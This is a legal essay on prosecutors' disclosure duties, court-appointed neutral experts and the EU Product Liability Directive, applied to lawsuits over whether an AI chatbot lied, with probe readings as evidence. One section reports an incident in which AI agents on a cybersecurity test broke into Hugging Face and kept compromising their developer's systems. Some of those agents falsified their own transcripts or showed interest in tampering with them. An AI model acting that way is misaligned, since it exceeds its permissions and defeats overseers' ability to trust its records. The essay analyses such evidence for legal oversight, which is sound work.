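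In *United States v. Agurs* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the duty to cases in which the defense had made no request. In *United States v. Bagley* (1985), it settled how important the withheld evidence has to be. Hughes Bagley, charged with drug and firearms offenses, had asked for any "deals, promises or inducements" to witnesses. The government disclosed none and gave him affidavits in which its two main witnesses said that nobody had promised them a reward. But the day before they signed the last of the affidavits, both witnesses had signed contracts under which a federal agency would pay them if their information achieved its purpose. Each later received $300. The prosecutor said he had not known about the contracts, and Bagley got copies through a freedom-of-information request more than two years after his trial.

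Under *Bagley*, evidence is material if there is a "reasonable probability" that disclosure would have changed the result, meaning one large enough to undermine confidence in the outcome. The test is the same whether or not the defense requested the evidence. The justices did not require prosecutors to hand over the whole file, though they acknowledged that an incomplete answer to a specific request can do extra damage, because the defense may assume that nothing else exists and drop a promising line of inquiry.

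In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), New Orleans prosecutors had told a murder defendant's lawyer that there was "no exculpatory evidence of any nature". But the police had a statement from an eyewitness who described the killer as about 5'4" or 5'5", with a medium build. The defendant, Curtis Kyles, was thin and about six feet tall. The informant who had led the police to him was 5'5" and weighed 159 pounds.

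The Court ordered a new trial and held that a prosecutor must find out what favorable evidence the police and others working for the government have. Louisiana had wanted leeway for evidence that the police never passed on to prosecutors. Justice Souter replied that this would let the police decide whether trials were fair.

*Kyles* also requires courts to weigh all the withheld evidence together, which would matter especially for weak probes. Suppose the chat logs in the heater dispute put the probability of a lie at 30%, and the developer has "lie" readings from four independent probes. Each reading is 1.5 times as likely if the statement was a lie as if it was an honest mistake. One reading raises the probability to 39%, so the developer still wins, but all four together raise it to 68%, so the customer wins. A developer that considered each reading separately could dismiss all four in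 good faith.

### Prosecutors judge their own evidence

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Bagley*, objected that the materiality test requires prosecutors to predict before trial how much a piece of evidence will turn out to have mattered. He thought this invited them "to gamble, to play the odds". He also thought many would withhold evidence in good faith, because a prosecutor who is sure of the defendant's guilt tends to find contrary evidence unconvincing.

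His best illustration came from Jon Newman, who gave a roomful of state prosecutors a hypothetical case in 1967. Several witnesses to a bank robbery identify the suspect, but another customer who was in the bank looks at him and says, "This is not the man." When Newman asked who would give the defense that customer's name, two people raised their hands.

A developer would face the same temptation. Suppose its engineers are 95% sure that the heater chatbot made an honest mistake, and a probe with the 90/10 error rates used earlier reads "lie". The reading raises their estimate of the probability of a lie from 5% to only 32%, so they can tell themselves that it would not change the outcome, even though it would move a judge who started at even odds to 90%.

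Marshall also cited *Ashley v. Texas*, a murder case that closely resembles selection among probe readings. Prosecutors gave the defense a psychiatrist's report that the defendant was sane, but withheld reports from another psychiatrist and a psychologist that he was insane. The defense had argued self-defense at trial, so the withheld reports had no bearing on the case it presented. Marshall argued that with them, the defense might have presented a different case.

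He would have required prosecutors to disclose everything that might reasonably seem favorable. If they failed to, the conviction would stand only if the government proved beyond a reasonable doubt that the omission had made no difference. The majority in *Kyles* pointed out that even a rule this strict leaves the prosecutor to decide what counts as favorable, which often depends on the rest of the evidence. For example, a witness statement may not seem important until someone notices that it contradicts another. This is much less of a problem for probes, because a developer can list every score for the disputed sentence without deciding whom any of them helps.

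### How prosecutors hid a blood test

Harry Connick, whose name was on Louisiana's brief in *Kyles*, was the district attorney in New Orleans. In early 1985, his office charged John Thompson with the murder of Raymond Liuzza. The victims of an unrelated attempted robbery saw the publicity and identified Thompson as their attacker. According to the ABA Journal's *A Real-Life Grisham Story*, prosecutors tried the robbery first because a conviction would help them get a death sentence for the murder.

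The U.S. Supreme Court's *Connick v. Thompson* (2011) describes how prosecutors handled a piece of cloth from a robbery victim's pants, stained with the robber's blood. Two days before Thompson's robbery trial, prosecutor Bruce Whittaker received a laboratory report that the blood was type B. He said he put the report on the desk of James Williams, who was trying the case, but Williams denied seeing it. On the first day of trial, Williams's colleague Gerry Deegan checked all the physical evidence out of the police property room, then checked everything except the cloth into the courthouse. Neither trial prosecutor mentioned the cloth or the report, and the jury convicted Thompson.

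At the murder trial a few weeks later, Thompson did not testify because of the robbery conviction. The jury convicted him, and he received a death sentence. In 1994, Deegan learned that he was dying and told a friend, former prosecutor Michael Riehlmann, that he had suppressed blood evidence. Riehlmann advised him to come forward, but Deegan did not, and Riehlmann told nobody for five years.

Louisiana scheduled Thompson's execution for May 20, 1999. About a month before, an investigator for his lawyers found a microfiche copy of the report in the crime laboratory's archives. Thompson's blood was type O. Courts threw out both convictions, and in 2003 Connick's office tried him for the murder again. This time the defense had ten exhibits that prosecutors had not disclosed at the first trial. The jury acquitted him after 35 minutes. He had spent 18 years in prison, 14 of them on death row.

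No evidence showed that the prosecutors had ever tested Thompson's blood or knew its type. After the report came to light, they disagreed about whether *Brady* had required them to disclose it if they did not know his blood type, and Connick maintained that it had not. On his view, a prosecutor could avoid the duty by not running a simple test. A developer could similarly record a "lie" score, never measure the probe's error rates on honest mistakes, and then say that the score had no known meaning. A disclosure duty for probes should therefore cover the raw score, whatever the developer believes it is worth.

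### Why Thompson's damages claim failed

Thompson sued the district attorney's office under a federal civil rights law. A suit against the prosecutors themselves was unlikely to succeed, because US law generally gives them immunity from damages for how they conduct a trial. Connick conceded that withholding the report had violated *Brady*, so the remaining question was whether the office was responsible.

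*Prosecutors' Civil Liability for Brady Violations* (Welty, 2011) summarizes the evidence that the office gave no formal training on *Brady*, but that its prosecutors generally knew about the rule and its policy was to give laboratory reports to the defense. The jury rejected the claim that the office had a policy of violating *Brady*, but found that it had failed to train its prosecutors and awarded Thompson $14 million.

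The Supreme Court reversed, five to four. Under this law, local governments are liable only for their own wrongs and not automatically for those of their employees. A failure to train employees counts as the government's own wrong if it shows "deliberate indifference" to people's rights. To prove such indifference, a plaintiff ordinarily needs to show a pattern of similar violations. The office had committed earlier *Brady* violations, but Justice Thomas found them too different because none had involved blood evidence, a laboratory report or scientific evidence of any kind, according to the passage quoted by Courthouse News. He added that prosecutors are trained lawyers with professional duties, so a district attorney may normally rely on them to know the law.

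In dissent, Justice Ginsburg thought the evidence showed pervasive disregard for *Brady* in the office. She noted that Connick had ended a grand jury investigation of the withheld report after one day. The prosecutor leading the investigation offered his resignation in protest.

Ginsburg had the better argument about similarity. If only earlier violations involving the same kind of evidence count, an office faces little risk the first time it hides a new kind. A prosecutor's office that withheld probe readings would be in that position today, because no pattern could exist yet. A private developer would not get the same protection, since companies are ordinarily liable for wrongs their employees commit at work.

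### Open files and the Michael Morton Act

Open-file rules are meant to avoid the materiality problem by letting the defense see nearly everything the prosecution has. The Constitution does not require this, as the Court noted in *Kyles*, but states can. Texas moved toward open-file disclosure after the case of Michael Morton, who spent almost 25 years in prison for his wife's murder before DNA evidence cleared him in 2011. His trial lawyers had never received a transcript in which his mother-in-law told the police that the couple's three-year-old son had described the attack and said his father was not home.

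Texas's Michael Morton Act took effect in 2014. If the defense asks, prosecutors must let it inspect and copy police reports, witness statements and other evidence, though not the state's work product. Even without a request, they must disclose anything that tends to negate guilt or reduce the punishment. The statute does not require a reasonable probability that the evidence would change the result, and the duty continues after trial. Before a guilty plea or trial, both sides must acknowledge a list of what the prosecution has handed over. In *Watkins v. State* (2021), the state's highest criminal court held that "material", in the provision on defense requests, means little more than "relevant".

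It is hard to tell how much the Act has reduced withholding, because nobody can count evidence that stays hidden and the number of known violations can mislead. Suppose prosecutors hide evidence in 100 cases before a reform, and 10 of these come to light. Afterward they hide evidence in only 50, but better access exposes 15. Known violations have risen by half even though withholding has fallen by half. A useful study would have to audit a random sample of closed cases, comparing police and laboratory files with what the defense received.

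An open file might not have helped Thompson, because Connick's office already had a policy of disclosing laboratory reports and someone can always leave a document out of the file. Thompson survived because the laboratory kept its own copy of the report in an archive that the trial prosecutors had apparently not touched. For a developer, the closest equivalent would be a log that automatically copies each score to storage that the engineers and lawyers on the case cannot edit.

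### How far the analogy holds

The argument for extending *Brady* to developers rests on who has the information. As the Court wrote in *Kyles*, the prosecution "alone can know what is undisclosed". The developer of a closed model likewise controls the weights, activations and logs, and the customer cannot tell how many probes the developer has run. Marshall also stressed that the state has far more resources than most defendants. The gap between an AI company and the owner of a burned floor may be just as wide.

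But the Court has always based the duty on more than control of information. In *Bagley*, Justice Blackmun called it a "limited departure from a pure adversary model" and justified it by the prosecutor's role as the representative of a government whose interest is in justice rather than winning. A developer's lawyer, by contrast, has a client who wants to win. The constitutional guarantee of due process also applies only to governments, and the customer stands to lose money rather than liberty or life.

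Civil parties also have less need for such a duty, because they have much stronger powers of discovery than most criminal defendants. The customer's lawyers can demand a list of every probe the developer applied to the disputed conversation and can question its engineers under oath. A duty to volunteer the list would mainly help customers who have no lawyer or whose lawyer does not know what to ask for. It would make a bigger difference for runs that the developer may lawfully withhold, such as those by consulting experts, but the arguments for confidentiality are also strongest for those runs.

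The federal courts have tried something like a civil *Brady* rule. From 1993, a procedural rule required each side to identify, without being asked, witnesses and documents relevant to facts that the other side had alleged in detail, even if they hurt its own case. Justice Scalia objected that lawyers would have to use their skills to help their opponents. Many district courts opted out, and in 2000 the rulemakers narrowed the duty to material that a party may use to support its own case. A general duty to volunteer unfavorable probe readings would have to overcome the same resistance.

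*Brady* should apply directly to probe readings in one situation. Suppose the government prosecutes the heater chatbot's developer for fraud, and the government's analysts run five probes, of which four read "lie" and one reads "honest". The "honest" reading is favorable to the accused, so the rule would protect the developer. Under *Kyles*, prosecutors could not excuse a failure to disclose it by saying the analysts never told them.

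Prosecutors could still argue that the "honest" reading was immaterial. If the probes are independent and have the 90/10 error rates, the four "lie" readings raise the probability of a lie from 50% to 99.98%, and adding the "honest" one lowers it only to 99.86%. But the probes may not be independent. The four could share a flaw that the fifth lacks, such as a tendency to misclassify a persona as a lie, and the defense may have no reason to look for this flaw unless it sees the fifth reading. A duty like the one in Texas, which has no materiality test, would be much safer for this kind of evidence.

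### A narrower duty for developers

A full *Brady*-type duty for model internals would require a developer to disclose every score for the disputed sentence, or for a close imitation of the conversation, even without a request, and whether or not it planned to offer a reading. Following *Kyles*, its lawyers would have to ask the safety team, outside contractors and anyone running AI agents for the company. The duty would last until the case ended. The Court warned in *Bagley* that holding prosecutors responsible for even trivial omissions would impose an impossible burden, but a computer can produce a list of scores in seconds.

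Cost is therefore a weaker objection than deterrence, since developers that expected to win would again do better not to probe their models.

A better trigger for disclosure would be the honest-error defense itself. A developer that only disputes whether the heater caused the fire makes no claim about what its model believed, and could withhold its readings unless the customer obtained them in discovery. A developer that pleads honest error does make a claim about what the model believed, even if it relies only on chat logs. Suppose those logs put the probability of a lie at 30%, but the chatbot's monitoring system scored the disputed sentence as a lie when the chatbot wrote it. With the 90/10 error rates, that score raises the probability to 79%. Under a rule like New Mexico's, the developer could still plead honest error and win without offering any reading or disclosing the score.

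The duty should probably cover only readings from routine monitoring and ordinary safety work. Runs that lawyers commission could stay private until the developer offers one of its own readings as evidence. Developers would then run every new probe through their lawyers once a complaint arrived, but they could not use this method to withhold scores that already existed. The duty would also need separate sanctions for deleting those scores.

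The duty to disclose should bind whoever controls the saved model and the logs. For a closed model, that is usually the developer. If the shop had run an open-weight model on its own servers, the shop would hold the activations, and the developer might have nothing to disclose.

Judges could order this kind of disclosure in individual cases, but a general duty should come from legislators or the committees that write procedural rules. In *Brady*, Justice White wanted to leave even criminal discovery to them. Legislators or rules committees could limit the duty to statements by AI models, which no constitutional ruling on due process would do.

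## Neutral analysts, from the breast implant panel to outside investigations of AI incidents

Disclosure duties leave the developer in charge of testing its own model. A court could instead appoint an analyst who works for neither side and has no reason to prefer an "honest" reading to a "lie" reading. American judges have had this power for decades but rarely use it.

### Rule 706

Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a judge appoint an expert witness at a party's request or on her own initiative. The parties may suggest candidates, and the expert must agree to serve. The expert reports any findings to both sides, and either side may question the expert under oath before trial and cross-examine them at trial. In most civil cases, the parties pay the expert in shares that the judge sets. They can still call their own experts.

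Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal trial judges for *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993). Only about one judge in five had ever appointed an expert, and about half of those had done so only once. Judges usually recruited the experts themselves, often through personal or professional contacts, according to a passage quoted in *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001). They chose the parties' nominees much less often.

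### Choosing the breast implant panel

The best-known use of Rule 706 came in lawsuits over silicone gel breast implants. The plaintiffs claimed that silicone had caused lupus and other diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. By October 1999, more than 27,000 of these cases had gone to one federal judge in Alabama, Sam Pointer, for pretrial work.

A manufacturer had suggested a neutral panel in 1994, but Pointer thought it would be too expensive. Two years later, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for one. Judges in New York and Oregon had begun appointing their own experts, and the lawyers feared that these appointments would keep their witnesses away from juries. Pointer granted the request in May 1996 over the manufacturers' objections.

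He left the search to three physicians, a mathematician, a law professor and a physicist with a law degree. The search lasted six months and involved phone calls with hundreds of scientists, according to Hooper and colleagues. The selectors ruled out anyone who had studied breast implants or taken a public position on them, and looked for researchers in related fields. One scientist they chose knew the epidemiology of breast cancer but had not reviewed the implant studies.

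Candidates had to sign a form certifying that they had no conflicts of interest. One candidate reported no conflicts by telephone, but later admitted testifying for a manufacturer six months earlier for a five-figure fee, and then refused to sign. In August and September 1996, Pointer appointed an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist, all of whom had turned the job down at least once.

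### What the panel found and how the parties challenged it

Pointer worked with both sides to draft questions for the panel. He asked the panel how far existing research gave a reliable basis for concluding that implants cause or worsen the diseases in question. He also asked whether other qualified people could legitimately disagree with its answers. The members reviewed published studies but did no new research.

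Each panel member wrote one chapter of the November 1998 report. The epidemiologist found no association between implants and any of the connective tissue diseases. The toxicologist concluded that most animal data showed no effect on autoimmune disease. The immunologist considered many of the studies inadequate but concluded that silicone had not caused a general abnormality in the women's immune cells. The rheumatologist found that many of the reported complaints were common in the general population and formed no distinctive pattern.

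Lawyers for both sides questioned the panel's members in February 1999, and again on video over eight days in April. Judge Pointer ruled that the members had no special privilege and had to hand over their notes, including those in the margins of articles. By the same reasoning, a neutral analyst of a model, unlike a developer's consulting expert, would have to disclose the probe runs she abandoned.

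The questioning revealed that one member had asked a manufacturer to help fund a medical conference unrelated to implants. The conflict form told members to report such changes to the selectors, who had already disbanded. The plaintiffs asked Pointer to disqualify the member and withdraw the report. He refused because he found the member's work unbiased and the instructions ambiguous, but he let the plaintiffs cross-examine the member about the request at length.

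### Cost and effect

The panel took more than three years and cost almost $1 million, most of which the federal courts paid. The parties paid over $1 million more for lawyers to represent the panel members, who had little experience of being questioned under oath. As of March 2001, the video testimony was still not ready for use at trials. The report seemed to have encouraged settlements, though Hooper and colleagues could not yet assess its full effect. They add that later independent panels of scientists reached consistent conclusions.

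Judge Robert Jones in Oregon used a faster process for about 70 of the cases. He appointed four scientists as technical advisors, outside Rule 706, to help him decide whether the plaintiffs' experts were reliable enough to testify. The process took about four months and cost $76,000. Jones relied on his first cousin, a medical school professor, to find the advisors. Several lawyers complained that they'd had little say in the choice. Jones excluded the plaintiffs' evidence on causation but delayed his final judgment until the national panel reported.

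The national panel cost about $75 per case, including the lawyers, compared with about $1,100 in Oregon. Either approach would be far too expensive for a dispute over one burned floor. But if hundreds of customers complained about the same chatbot, an analyst could measure the error rates of her probes once and use them in every case.

### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behavior. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day as the outside investigators' findings, says the company also brought in CrowdStrike, a security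 firm, to validate key findings.

Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of their investigation in unusual detail. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models.

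OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13 and agreed with them on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions covered which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether they tried to conceal what they were doing. The agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. The date limit also excluded the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

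Within these limits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts with the full chain of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators also spoke with nine researchers. But they could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not test how the model would have behaved under other conditions or compute its activations, both of which an analyst in the heater dispute would need to do.

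OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from the report. OpenAI allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had over 100. The investigators kept the right to describe the terms of their work and to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They stated that it had not, except where noted in the report. They also adjusted the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They acknowledge that they made some judgment calls because they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions.

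In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a post about the report on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that nobody should call such a report independent when OpenAI could redact it and refuse the investigators access next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice when the first records proved inadequate. That point is fair to OpenAI, but it also supports the objection, because further access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR itself had called for independent researchers to conduct, or at least review, investigations of the most serious incidents. A court order could give an analyst access that the developer cannot withdraw.

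### A test for missing records

The investigators also checked how much of the relevant activity they had not seen. At first, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. Wijk and colleagues took 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the transcript each one came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

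OpenAI then provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of them duplicates, which it had selected with a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action and six more to a likely author. They also changed their findings after learning from the fuller records that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts.

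A neutral analyst could look for undisclosed probe runs in the same way. Suppose the developer's servers logged thousands of accesses to the activations for the disputed conversation, and the developer left 10% of them off its list of runs. If the analyst checks 30 random log entries against the list, the chance of finding no omissions is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The test would miss runs on a private copy of the activations.

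The falsified entries show that logs produced by AI agents can be unreliable. The investigators found them in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, although all of them seemed to be small experiments. If a developer has an agent run its probes, a separate system that the agent can't alter should record the runs.

### A court procedure for the heater dispute

A judge could appoint an analyst under Rule 706 on the following terms:

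1. Selection. Each side proposes three candidates and may object to the other's. The judge chooses one who has signed a conflict form, and names a court officer to receive any updates to it until the case ends.
2. Model. The developer loads the exact checkpoint that answered the customer onto an isolated computer at its offices. The analyst compares the file's hash with the one recorded when the chatbot was in use.
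3. Access. She may run her own code on the model and read any of its activations. The developer's staff may not watch her work or read her logs.
4. Protective order. She may not take the weights off the premises or use what she learns for any other purpose.
5. Questions. Both sides submit written questions and test statements. She answers each question or explains why she can't.
6. Plan. She deposits a registered protocol before she scores the disputed sentence.
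7. Results. Both sides receive every score, with its settings, on the same day. The developer may ask the judge to keep particular details from the public, but may not edit the report or withhold anything from the customer's expert.
8. Challenge. Both sides may question her under oath and request further runs, which she reports separately from the planned ones.

The judge would control the scope, the access and the text of the report. OpenAI largely controlled all three in the Hugging Face investigation. Pointer's panel worked under similar judicial control, but its members could read published studies in any library, while an analyst of a closed model can't start work until the developer gives her access.

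### Trade secrets and stolen weights

A judge can't learn from a general description of linear probes whether a particular probe registers obedience as honesty. A developer might still argue that such a description is enough. A California court accepted a similar argument in *Chubbs* (2015), a dispute over the code of the DNA program TrueAllele, as Cen and colleagues recount. It reasoned that the defense expert already understood the method from patents and published articles. But TrueAllele's developer had produced much of the evidence that the program worked. In *Pickett*, the New Jersey court that ordered access noted that he had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies offered to it. A developer's published error rates for its own probe call for caution for the same reason.

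The weights need stronger protection than the probe, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Inspection at the developer's offices reduces this risk because the analyst leaves with only scores, settings and her own code. The Northern District of California's model protective order for patent cases similarly provides for inspection of source code on a secured computer with no internet access.

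An analyst who works on the developer's premises depends on its staff. Wijk and colleagues could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. A court's analyst would also need the developer's engineers to load the model, and they could load the wrong version by mistake or on purpose. The analyst could check the model's hash and also replay saved conversations to see whether the probabilities the model assigns to its words match those in the original logs.

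### Finding someone independent

The breast implant panel's selectors could exclude everyone who had studied implants because many other scientists knew the relevant methods, but a court that excluded everyone who had published on lie-detection probes might find nobody qualified. Many people who can probe a large model probably work for an AI company, used to, or rely on one for research funding or access to models. The selectors had a similar problem with toxicologists, many of whom had worked for the manufacturers.

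A judge may therefore have to accept an academic who has published on probes but has no ties to the developer or its competitors, whose employees might prefer a "lie" reading. The judge could pair the academic with a statistician from outside the field. The conflict-of-interest form should cover free credits, early access to models and job applications as well as fees and shares. METR's policy of refusing payment removes one motive to please a developer, but an evaluator that needs access to the developer's next model still has another.

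The analyst's software can also have ties to the subject of the investigation. The METR and Redwood investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts because they were so long, but about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It also left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure, and they did not notice the omission for some time. An analyst in the heater dispute should use a model from another company, or an open-weight one, and check a random sample of its work by hand.

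### Why a neutral analyst still needs a plan

Suppose again that three of 12 acceptable probes read "honest" for the disputed sentence and the other nine read "lie". A neutral analyst who picks one probe without knowing the results has a 25% chance of getting "honest". This is much fairer than letting the developer choose. But if the judge appointed two such analysts and they picked different probes, they would contradict each other 41% of the time. With only one analyst, the outcome of the case could depend on whom the judge appointed.

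The Hugging Face investigation shows how much a neutral analyst's finding can depend on definitions. Wijk and colleagues, who had no stake in the result, report that at least 20% of the agents clearly showed interest in tampering with their transcripts. They also disclose that some of their earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and counted other kinds of tampering with the scoring, were around 50%.

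The neutral experts on breast implants also differed. Jones's epidemiologist generally thought the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had used sound reasoning and methods, while Pointer's found no association between implants and disease. These answers are compatible because the judges had asked different questions, but a court that heard only one would have had a different impression of the science. One member of Pointer's panel wished Pointer had appointed two experts in each field.

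Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, doubts that appointed panels are a general solution. She argues in *Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation* that such formulas ignore the contingencies in how scientists produce evidence. Her objection applies even more strongly to probes, because Pointer's panel judged other people's studies, while a neutral analyst of a model has to produce the evidence, and each choice the analyst makes can affect it.

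Her expectations can also affect what she reports. Suppose she thinks chatbots seldom lie. When her first probe reads "lie", she assumes something is wrong, switches to a second, independent probe and reports that reading instead. With the 90/10 error rates, she will report "honest" for 99% of honest mistakes and 19% of lies. The likelihood ratio of her "honest" reading is then 5.2 instead of 9, even though she wants neither side to win. A plan fixed in advance would keep her from switching probes because a result surprised her.

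A multiverse report would address the other problem, that the result may depend on which probe the analyst happens to pick. Pointer's question about legitimate disagreement would be a good one to include in the judge's order, because an analyst of a model can answer it with numbers. In the 12-probe example, she would report that three probes read "honest" and nine read "lie", and give the measured error rates of each.

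A neutral analyst's probes could all agree and still be wrong, because they might all score obedience favorably. She would have no motive to hide this flaw, but she might not think to look for it. The customer's expert would look for it, which is a good reason to let both sides supply test statements.

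## Adverse inferences and the EU Product Liability Directive

A neutral analyst can't read a model's activations if the developer refuses access or has deleted the model. A court can respond with an adverse inference, a conclusion against a party based on its failure to produce or preserve evidence. The new EU Product Liability Directive requires such an inference in lawsuits over defective products, including AI systems. In US federal courts, the harshest inference from lost electronic records requires proof of intent.

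### Which products and harms the Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. Under it, manufacturers must pay for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, this includes AI systems used over the internet, and an AI system's developer counts as its manufacturer.

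The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. It excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used only for work. The recitals also exclude purely financial losses. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* gives the example of a bad career tip from a language model, which would not qualify. The burned floor in the heater dispute would qualify if it was in the customer's home. A customer whose only loss was paying too much for a heater because of the chatbot's answer would have no claim under the Directive.

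The developer could object that the false answer was information, which is not a product according to the recitals. The rules therefore do not cover the contents of an e-book, for example. The customer could reply that the chatbot is software, which according to the recitals can cause damage "through its execution", and that her complaint is about how it behaves when a shop gives it sales instructions. Her argument seems stronger, but no court has had a chance to decide the point. If the chatbot counts as a component of the shop's product, the developer could also try to show that the shop's design, including those instructions, caused the defect.

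The honest-error defense does little to help a developer under the Directive, as in US cases that treat AI systems as products. But the Directive does not replace national contract or fraud law, and a customer who sues under those laws may still have to prove what the developer knew or what its model represented internally.

The Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. The original text used December 9, but the 1985 law continued only for products released before that day, so neither law would have covered products released on December 9. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* fixed the gap. Older chatbots stay under the 1985 law unless someone substantially modifies them. Under the recitals, a substantial update, or a substantial change through an AI system's continuous learning, counts as a new release.

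### Court-ordered disclosure under Article 9

Under Article 9, a person suing over a defective product must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. If the person then asks for relevant evidence that the defendant has, the court must order the defendant to disclose it, within certain limits. The customer could probably show that the claim is plausible with the chat transcript, the heater's data sheet and photographs of the floor. However, the Directive does not define plausibility, as Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* points out.

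The court may order disclosure only of what is necessary and proportionate, and it must consider everyone's legitimate interests, including trade secrets. A trade secret does not automatically prevent disclosure. The court can limit who may read a document or attend a hearing, or allow only redacted copies. It can also require the defendant to present evidence in an easily understandable form. A defendant that shows it needs evidence from the claimant can also ask for disclosure.

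In the heater dispute, the customer could ask for the sales instructions, the monitoring logs and a list of every probe run on the conversation. The developer could not refuse the list simply because it had never made one, since under the recitals disclosable evidence includes documents that a defendant has to create by compiling or classifying the available evidence. A request for all the developer's interpretability research would probably fail because the recitals discourage unspecific searches. They also protect legally privileged information, so probe runs that lawyers commissioned might stay private.

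Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If nobody probed the disputed sentence, there is no reading to disclose, and a duty to compile existing evidence does not clearly include running a new probe.

### Presumptions under Article 10

The person suing normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 10, the court must presume a defect if any of these conditions is met:

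- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires.
- The product violates a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

The recitals explain that the presumption for nondisclosure is meant to encourage defendants to comply. They also say that a product violates a safety requirement if it lacks a logging function required by law. A manufacturer legally required to include logging therefore can't gain by leaving it out.

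Even after full disclosure, the court must also presume the defect or the causal link if a person faces excessive difficulty in proving it and shows that it is likely. The recitals name machine learning as a source of such difficulty and do not require the person to explain how the AI system works. Suppose a national court normally requires 90% certainty, and the evidence makes it 70% likely that the chatbot was unsafe. The customer would ordinarily lose. The Directive gives no percentages, but 70% would probably be enough under this presumption, and the developer would then have to prove that the chatbot was safe. A defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

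If the developer refuses to hand over its probe log, the court presumes that the chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. It would presume the same if every reading in the log were "honest". Neither this nor any of the Directive's other presumptions is a finding that the model lied, and a customer who also sues for fraud under national law would still have to prove knowledge. The recitals leave other penalties for nondisclosure to national law, so a court might draw a further inference under that law, but the Directive does not require it.

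The presumption also works only if someone notices that the developer has failed to disclose. A developer that lists one probe run and hides nineteen would appear to have complied.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who bring fault-based claims over AI, but the European Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

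### National versions of the Directive

Private parties can normally enforce rights under an EU directive against each other only once a country has put it into national law. The deadline for this one is December 9, 2026, and many countries seem likely to miss it. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), dated November 3, counts only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Twelve other countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. The count does not include Germany's new law, published a week earlier. On December 4, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland's government expected to meet the deadline but had not published a draft.

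Countries may not make the rules stricter or looser except where the Directive allows it, but their national versions already differ. According to Eversheds Sutherland, Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their wording of the difficulty that triggers a presumption. In a comparison of drafts from June 2026, Jones Day found that Sweden interprets the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice.

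Germany has extended disclosure to third parties, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains. If the customer sued only the shop, a German court could order the AI developer to produce evidence. But a third party may refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and if it withholds evidence, the court can only impose penalties, such as those for a witness who refuses to testify, and does not presume a defect. The customer would therefore do better to sue the developer as well.

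The German law also lets a court appoint an expert, in a separate proceeding, to assess whether material needs to stay confidential. On the other side, only the lawyers have access to the evidence at that stage. A&O Shearman mentions source code and training data as suitable material for this procedure, and a developer's probes would fit equally well.

### Lost records under US Rule 37(e)

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies when a party has lost electronic records it should have preserved for litigation. Under the text in *Amended Rule 37(e)*, the party must have failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the records, and it must be impossible to restore or replace them through further discovery. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice".

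The harshest measures require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. These measures are presuming that the lost information was unfavorable, telling the jury that it may or must presume so, and ending the case in the opponent's favor, according to the text reproduced by the website e-Discovery Team.

Before the current version of Rule 37(e) took effect in December 2015, several federal appeals courts had allowed an adverse inference when a party was merely negligent. The change covers only electronic records (*Rule 37(e)*, 2015), so it left those courts' approach to physical evidence in place. Allman (2024) calls the new requirement "specific intent".

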